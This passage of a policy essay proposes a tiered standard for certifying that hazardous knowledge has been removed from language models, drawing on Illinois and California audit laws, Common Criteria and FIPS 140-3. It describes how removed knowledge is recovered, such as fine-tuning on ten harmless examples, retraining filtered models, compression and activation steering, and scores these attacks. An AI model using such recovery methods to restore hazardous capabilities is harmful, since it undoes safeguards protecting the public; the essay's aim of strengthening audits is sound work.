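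The evidence for a removal certificate could be presented as a safety case. Özcan and colleagues point to the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases, which combine precise claims about a system with evidence and an argument connecting the two. Here, the claim would be the certificate's formula, and the argument would have to justify generalizing from the tested attacks to untested ones.

### What the new audit laws leave open

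Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on July 7, 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These auditors check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Akerman, a law firm, compares the approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure but doesn't judge which models are good. The auditors would therefore check for a removal test before each open release only if the developer had committed to one in its framework.

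The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* hardly distinguishes between modes of release. The engrossed version, which preceded the signed law, defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers closed models, fine-tuning services and open weights. Release matters mainly for security, because the framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights.

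Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Those laws therefore probably treat the three modes alike too. Latham & Watkins wrote in July that neither state had an equivalent to Illinois's mandatory audit.

California has since passed a voluntary scheme, SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office says it sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and takes effect on January 1. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes two kinds of audit, one that checks whether a system complies with state law and one that assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". If the final law keeps the second kind, a graded removal standard could be one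 of those standards.

Auditors who verify removal would need to be independent, because the developer usually pays them. The Illinois text prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. CIO Dive reports that a second California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. An issuer could adopt these rules unchanged.

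### Rating an attack by what it demands

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, offer a way to set the budget. Evaluators look for successful attacks and give each one points for what an attacker needs to carry it out. The total is called the attack potential.

| Factor | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
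| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Known to very few people: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Difficult access: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built devices: 9 |

A product gets no rating if the easiest successful attack on it scores below 10 points. It counts as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential at 10 to 13 points, "enhanced-basic" at 14 to 19, "moderate" at 20 to 24, and "high" at 25 or more.

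The attack that restored an RMU model with ten harmless examples would score about 3 on this scale, all for requiring a proficient person. It takes less than a day, and everything else it needs is public or standard. Retraining the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would score about 7 if the attacker already has the papers, because the rented processors might add 4 points for specialised equipment. If the attacker first has to spend two months assembling the papers with help from several kinds of expert, the total rises to 19, just short of "moderate". These scores are illustrative, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about several of them.

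The deployment mode affects the score mainly through opportunity. Anyone with a copy of the weights has unlimited access, while a hosted service can earn points by limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts. It earns few points against the ten-example attack, because uploading ten harmless examples gives the provider no reason for suspicion.

The scale would also account for attacks that a budget measured in training steps misses, such as compressing a model or steering its activations, which take time and skill but no training steps. Evaluators of smart cards score separately how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat. This distinction matters even more for open weights, because once one person publishes a copy with the knowledge restored, others only need to download it.

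The points don't carry over as easily. They reflect long experience with hardware and ordinary software, and nobody has checked whether 19 points on a language model represents as much protection as 19 points on a smart card. Adding the factors can also mislead. An attack that takes six months but no skill may score as high as one that takes a few days and rare knowledge, although these requirements deter quite different people. An issuer would do better to print all five ratings than only the total.

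### Levels for different surroundings

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices and software that hold encryption keys, has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible traces. A Level 3 device must erase its secrets when someone tampers with it, and a Level 4 device must also withstand attacks that use unusual voltage or temperature. A buyer can choose a low level for a device in a guarded room and a higher one for a device in a public place. Similarly, the level of certificate a model needs would depend on how it is released.

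Two features of the standard would be useful for certifying removal. The tester rates each area of a product separately, and the product's overall level is that of its weakest area. A model that resisted fine-tuning well but regained the removed knowledge after compression would then get a low grade for open weights, even if its average was high.

The standard also limits software to Level 2 at most if it runs on a machine whose owner can change the operating environment. Open weights are in a similar position, so an issuer could set a comparable limit on the level they can reach.

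The comparison has limits, since an encryption device can erase its key when someone opens the case, but a downloaded model is a file and can't respond to tampering. The device's tester also knows exactly which key must stay secret. Hazardous biology knowledge is harder to specify, because people can express it in many ways and infer some of it from what the model is supposed to keep.

### A possible tiered standard

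The standard in the following table combines the official texts, the two computer security standards and the evidence on how removal fails. No regulator has adopted it. For each mode, the table fills in four of the five parts of the certificate and adds the required tests and the events that end the certificate's validity. The remaining part, the topic with the test questions that stand in for it, is the same for all three modes.

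| | Closed model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified object | The hosted system with all features on | The whole process of training, removal and serving, including checkpoints | The weights alone |
| Permitted operations | Any inputs through the listed features | Any training the provider accepts, then any inputs | Any change to the model, including training with help from other models |
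| Required tests | Prompts written by people and by automated search, plus tampering tests as evidence about untried prompts | The smallest and largest jobs, on harmless, neighbouring and hazardous text, followed by prompt attacks | Prompts, compression, steering, pruning, merging, and fine-tuning with several learning rates and rescaled weights |
| Budget | Prompts per question, and computation on the attacker's own machines | Longest chain of jobs and total training, in examples and steps, with limits on learning rate or step length | Time, expertise, computation and money, with and without the hazardous papers |
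| Pass mark | Recovered score at or below a threshold based on a never-taught baseline | The same for every model served, with knowledge taught by uploads reported separately | $\rho$ of at least 0.9, and a minimum recovery cost set by the regulator |
| What ends validity | A new feature, a looser filter, leaked weights or publication of a close relative | All of these, higher training limits, or a skipped removal step | A cheaper attack, though copies stay in circulation |

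The budgets should reflect attacks that have worked. For a closed model, 5,000 prompts per question would cover searches as long as those in the prompt study *REBEL*, which used up to 4,220. Fine-tuning tests need several learning rates and random seeds, and the auditor should grade the most successful run.

A standard for open weights could adopt the attacker in the EU code, who has a budget of €1 million. Retraining the filtered models took about $100 of computation, and even with $50,000 for the papers, the attack would use only about a twentieth of that budget. The choice of attacker therefore largely determines who can pass.

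The pass mark has to allow for chance. If a model answers a share $\hat{s}$ of $n$ test questions correctly under the best attack, the auditor can require

$$\hat{s} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{s}\,(1-\hat{s})}{n}} \;\le\; \tau .$$

The number 1.645 gives about 95% confidence that the score on similar questions would not exceed the left-hand side. A model that scores 31% on 1,273 questions has an upper limit of 33.1%, so it passes at a threshold of 35%. With the same score on 100 questions, the limit is 38.6% and the model fails. The auditor should measure the score on questions that were not used to choose the attack.

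This margin accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for better attacks. The European Commission's code separately requires a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. To provide one, an issuer could lower the threshold by a few points, or multiply the required recovery cost by the typical ratio of designers' own estimates to the costs outsiders achieved.

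### Grading the invented model

The hypothetical model from the beginning scored 31% with the best prompts, 52% after a small fine-tune and at least 64% after a large one. The threshold was 35%. If the test used 1,273 questions, the model would pass as a closed model. Its certificate would list the features switched on, the number of prompts and the security level protecting the weights.

The model fails for a fine-tuning service that serves tuned models as they are. But suppose the provider removes the knowledge again after each fine-tuning job, and prompt attacks on the repaired models recover at most 32%. The upper limit is then 34.2%, so the service passes, even though its model still fails the small fine-tune test without that repair.

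With open weights, nobody can make the repair. In the earlier example of a suppressed model, recovery costs $10 and teaching a never-taught model costs $100, so $\rho$ is 0.1, far below the required 0.9. The $10 would also fall below any sensible minimum cost. To reach the top tier, the developer would probably have to train a new model on filtered data, and even that might satisfy only the requirement on $\rho$.

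### Whether the top tier is a ban on open release

If a regulator requires the open-weight certificate before release and nobody can obtain it, the requirement bans open release in practice. Judging by the evidence so far, the budget of €1 million would have this effect, because even a model that never saw the hazardous papers could learn them for much less. Supporters of open models could fairly complain that the technical threshold was a hidden ban.

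The standard need not apply to every open model, because many are too weak to help with a weapon even after further training on the topic. A developer could show this with a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. A model that stays below the danger level in such a test does not need a removal certificate.

Laws often use training computation to decide which models to cover. The Illinois text applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. By the usual estimate, each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, less than 1/4,000 of that limit. A standard with the Illinois limit would exempt models of that size, so the evidence for data filtering would come entirely from models the standard doesn't cover.

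Özcan and colleagues suggest forms of access between closed and open. Credentialed researchers could download a model under a scheme like those that protect medical data, or work with it in a controlled environment without seeing the weights. The controlled environment fits the middle tier better, because a downloaded copy can leak. Either would preserve some of open release's research value, though not the freedom to run a model privately or build a product on it.

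That still leaves models that are dangerous and easy to teach. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may fall outside any safe tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. The objection that the top tier amounts to a ban is correct for these models. It seems better for a regulator to say so and defend the decision than to impose the ban through an auditor's pass mark. The auditor can report how hard the removed knowledge is to recover, and the regulator can weigh that against the benefits of release.

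### Risk compared with models already public

Another objection is that regulators should judge only what a release adds. If people can already download a model with the same hazardous knowledge, refusing to certify another one protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues made this case for open models in 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, they would compare an open model's ability to find software flaws with existing tools and practices.

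In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also judged open models by the risk they add, and recommended monitoring rather than restricting them at that point. The second draft of the US AI Safety Institute's guidelines covers only added risk, measured against the tools available to attackers, including other models.

Let $M'$ be the best public model for the attacker's purpose. With the same budget for both models, the added score is

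$$\max_{a} s_T\big(a(M)\big) \;-\; \max_{a} s_T\big(a(M')\big).$$

This is a sensible quantity for deciding whether to release a model, but it can't replace the removal certificate. If $M$ still holds the knowledge, the developer hasn't removed it, even though $M'$ exists. A developer could honestly publish such a model with a statement that it adds little risk.

Comparing each release with the latest public model also lets the risk rise gradually. Suppose the best public model scores 40% and the rule allows each new one to score 3 points more. After five releases, the best score could reach 55%, although each increase looked small. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, the baseline never falls. A regulator could prevent this gradual rise by fixing the baseline as of a set date.

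The existing texts use different baselines. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A model's answer is therefore exempt if a textbook contains much the same information, but not if the only other source is another company's open model. This prevents each open model release from expanding the baseline for later models, at least until people copy model outputs onto ordinary websites.

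The EU code exempts a model from its security rules if it is less capable than a model whose weights are public. This could be a poor test of added risk if the code compares general ability. Suppose a developer carefully filters a hazardous topic out of a strong model and publishes the weights. A weaker closed model with good knowledge of the topic could then lose its protection against theft, even though the public model does not provide that knowledge.

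Özcan and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to compare the risks of open and closed models. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with weapons. In July 2025, an updated version of the open model DeepSeek R1 did better than Opus 4 on a combination of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's unpublished tests, so the results didn't show whether Opus 4 would have added any risk as an open model.

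A better comparison would use the same topic test and the same attacks on both models. The EU code has a stricter rule of this kind for developers who want to skip some tests because a model is similar to one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on both general and risk-specific benchmarks, and the reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code.

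### Developers who widen access later

A developer might obtain a certificate for a closed model, advertise the certificate, and then offer fine-tuning or publish the weights. The standard therefore lists the events that end a certificate. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the provider can switch off the new feature until the auditor has tested it. Measure 7.6 of the EU code takes a similar approach.

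The Illinois text requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Read literally, this duty might not apply when a developer releases the weights of a model it has served for a year, because the model is neither new nor modified. The release may still fall under the developer's framework, which has to cover the decision to deploy, because the text defines "deploy" broadly. A removal standard should avoid this doubt by treating every wider form of access as a new release, even if no weight has changed.

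Ending the certificate does little once the weights have been released. Latham & Watkins report that a developer who breaks the Illinois law can be fined at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, a small share of the revenue of a large developer, which is at least $500 million. For open release, a regulator would need the power to require the new certificate before publication, because copies can't be recalled by penalizing the developer later.

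A developer that hopes to publish a model eventually may, in good faith, choose the cheapest removal method that passes the first tier. When it later wants to open the weights, it may have to retrain the model from scratch, and the money already spent creates pressure to accept weak evidence. The issuer could offer a provisional open-weight grade early in development, when filtering the data is still cheap. The developer would then know what an open release requires without having to commit to one.

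### Hard steps between the tiers

Any sharp boundary gives providers a reason to stay just within it. If a lighter standard applied to services that allow up to 1,000 training steps, some providers would set their limit at exactly 1,000 even if their customers needed 1,200. Others might stop offering fine-tuning. If their customers then turned to open models, where no provider checks the result, the standard would have made things worse.

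Some of this pressure is intended. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists limits on fine-tuning among the ways to reduce misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes a warning from the first draft that fine-tuning "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking". A regulator would want a provider to drop a risky feature it can't make safe. The distortion is harmful when a small difference in the rules changes what providers offer but hardly changes the risk.

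An issuer can make the jumps between tiers less abrupt by certifying a curve instead of a single passing result. For each amount of training, the certificate would show the highest score that the auditor's attacks recovered. The invented model's curve would rise from 31% with no training to 64% after the large fine-tune. A provider could then see how much a slightly lower limit on training would reduce the recovered score, and a regulator could set stricter limits for more dangerous topics without creating new tiers.

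The curve has to include other settings as well as the number of steps, or a provider could look safe by testing only a low learning rate. For a service that repairs each model after training, the curve should show the scores after the repair. It might then be almost flat, and the provider would have little reason to tightly limit honest customers.

Testing also costs more as access widens. An auditor of a closed model mainly needs time, access and computing power. For a fine-tuning service, the auditor has to attack many fine-tuned models, and open weights add the expense of a baseline model that was never taught the knowledge. A small company could be unable to afford the top tier even if its removal worked. The EU code allows simpler forms of compliance for small companies, but an attacker gains just as much from a small company's model. Making the evidence cheaper would be safer than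 lowering the pass mark. For instance, developers could use Deeb and Roger's split test in place of a full baseline, or several could share one baseline.
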